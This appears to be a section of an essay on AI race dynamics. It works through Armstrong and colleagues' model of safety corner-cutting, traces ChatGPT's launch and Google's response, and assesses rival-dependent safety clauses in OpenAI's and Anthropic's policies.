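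A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leading team is ahead of the next by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*.

1. To overtake the leader, the next team must lower its own safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to it.
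2. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the next team.
3. The next team has no reason to cut corners as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead.

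Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. When µ is 2, the possible differences in capability are twice as large as the most that a team can gain by cutting safety. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
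| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in these examples. Knowing how close rivals are also makes it more likely, because a team with a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Public rankings like Epoch's may therefore do some harm, although they also help governments and customers. Real companies fall between the last two columns, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in development.

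The model's exact percentages mean little. It assumes a single race with no second chance, whereas real AI companies release many products and can learn from small failures. It also assumes that safety work only slows development, though RLHF made OpenAI's models both better behaved and easier to sell. And it leaves out regulators, who could forbid low safety levels.

The model's most important simplification for the Charter is that all the teams want the same things. OpenAI's case for being at the frontier was that it would care more about safety than whoever might otherwise lead. The model can't represent such a team directly, but its arithmetic still applies to one. If a careful leader chose complete safety with a lead of 0.1, a rival with a safety level just under 0.9 would beat it. Caring more about safety would not be enough without a long lead, less reckless rivals or a rule that applied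 to every team.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project would have done much of this by reducing the number of competitors and showing that OpenAI did not mind who won. In their model, that promise improves safety more than a small lead does.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

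In the model, teams are already racing, and each one's capability is fixed. In reality, a company can make others join the race or speed up. OpenAI did this by releasing ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022.

OpenAI had little technical lead when it released ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5. It was ahead mainly in its willingness to let anyone use such a system. Google had its own large language models, including a chatbot called LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release them to the public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January it reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing products, and to speed up its reviews of whether they were fair and ethical.

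Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a factual error, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. On 7 February Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. In March Google opened Bard to the public, Anthropic released Claude, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie.

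Some of these products would have appeared anyway. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out. But Google's change of policy is unusually clear evidence that OpenAI led a competitor to take more risk.

The rush did not quickly produce a better model. The best version of Google's PaLM 2, from May 2023, scored more than 11 points below GPT-4, and Epoch's table lists no Google model above GPT-4 until May 2024. Within weeks Google had become willing to release its models, but it took more than a year to catch up in capability. By starting a contest over products, OpenAI gave up some of the calm it might have had while its technical lead lasted.

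OpenAI's defence is iterative deployment. If laboratories had kept chatbots private for a few more years, the public might have met a much more powerful system with no experience of the mistakes such systems make, and governments would have had less time to prepare. ChatGPT did make politicians pay attention, and the Senate hearing, the White House commitments and the Bletchley summit all followed within a year.

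Altman also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it might be safer to develop AGI sooner but gradually. If developers waited while the world kept making more chips, somebody could later use all of them at once and make a sudden leap. This argument depends on the supply of chips growing whether or not AI companies do well, but ChatGPT's success encouraged those companies, including OpenAI, to order far more chips.

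The argument for giving society time to adapt is stronger, but it supports releasing a weak system early more than it supports a race. OpenAI could have let society adjust to ChatGPT without wanting Google to shorten its reviews. It may not have foreseen the reaction to ChatGPT, since it expected much less interest than it got, but it had seen that reaction by the time it released GPT-4.

### Costly signals

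The best-known criticism of the launch came from Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. In October 2023, she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper is about how companies and governments can use costly signals to show that they mean what they say about AI.

OpenAI sent such a signal by testing GPT-4 for months before its release, when it could have been selling the model, and by publishing a system card full of the model's faults. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which kept Claude private until other companies had released similar products, and so avoided encouraging the "frantic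 corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

As a signal, Anthropic's restraint probably required the greater sacrifice. Anthropic gave up the chance to release Claude before ChatGPT, though nobody knows whether Claude would have become as famous. But hardly anyone outside the company knew about this at the time, and a signal can't make rivals more cautious if they don't see it. By the time Anthropic explained its decision, in March 2023, Google and Microsoft had already launched their chatbots.

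According to the New York Times, Altman complained to Toner that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. The next month she voted to dismiss him. Her position on the board gave her inside knowledge but also makes her a participant in the dispute. However, readers need not rely on her word for how Google responded.

When a company's lead is short, delaying a release for testing is a more convincing signal of its priorities, but also a rarer one. A company with a one-year lead loses little by testing for three months, so outsiders learn little from the delay. If its lead is only seven weeks, the same delay shows that it will accept being overtaken.

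### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have since changed their safety rules to account for pressure from rivals. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

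This makes some sense. If anyone can already use a dangerous model, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm. And if a careful company loses its customers to a careless one, its caution won't have made anyone safer.

However, the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. Another company with a similar clause could then cite two weaker examples. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which makes this easier for outsiders to notice, but it decides for itself whether the conditions for an adjustment hold.

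Anthropic's February 2026 policy goes further and no longer promises a pause if the company lacks a significant lead. By early September 2026, no Anthropic model had held first place on Epoch's index for more than 86 days. If "significant" means even four months, Anthropic had never had such a lead with a released model, so the promise would never have applied. Unreleased models like Mythos could give Anthropic a longer lead, but outsiders would have trouble checking.

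A delay that applies to everyone avoids this problem. When the White House held up both Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, neither company could expect to lose much ground to the other by waiting. Hashim criticised the lack of defined standards for these decisions but thought it good that the government was acting at all. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

American developers as a group also have a longer lead over China than any one of them has over the others. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro, released four months earlier. If OpenAI paused alone for three months, it would lose its lead over Anthropic, but if every American developer paused with it, the United States might still be ahead of China.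 Fear of China is therefore a better argument against a long pause than against a short one that all American developers join.

### What outlasts a lead

OpenAI's longest-lasting influence has come from its published research. Other developers still use RLHF, which OpenAI first published a paper on in 2017, even though the company has lost and regained first place several times since GPT-4. A lead may still help a developer discover something first. With a 103-day lead, for instance, it could study a new kind of failure for about three months before a rival had a model that could show it.

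A system card can also stay influential after its model is out of date. Californian legislators cited GPT-4's card in 2025, when the model was long out of date. The warnings in a card become outdated much sooner. A report that a model can help with a particular kind of attack is news only until another available model can do the same, because governments can then learn it from someone else. The expectation that developers will report such capabilities remains.

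A company must be at the frontier to have access to governments, but it need not be in the lead. Officials and testing institutes kept dealing with OpenAI while Anthropic or Google led. They want to see the most capable models, so they would probably lose interest in a company that fell a year or two behind, but they would not lose interest over a gap of seven weeks.

OpenAI's control over how people use a particular capability ends much sooner. It lasted four to seven months for GPT-2 and about two years for GPT-3. When a rival now offers something similar after three months, a customer OpenAI refuses can go to that rival, so OpenAI's refusal then protects the public only if the rival refuses too.

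The shortest-lived benefit of a lead is the ability to slow down without being overtaken, because any delay uses up the lead. OpenAI's typical lead would have covered its training pauses of two weeks in August 2026 and 11 days in September. But it had no lead when it paused in August, since Anthropic's Fable 5 was in first place on Epoch's later table. A company can always pause if it accepts that rivals may gain ground by continuing to train.
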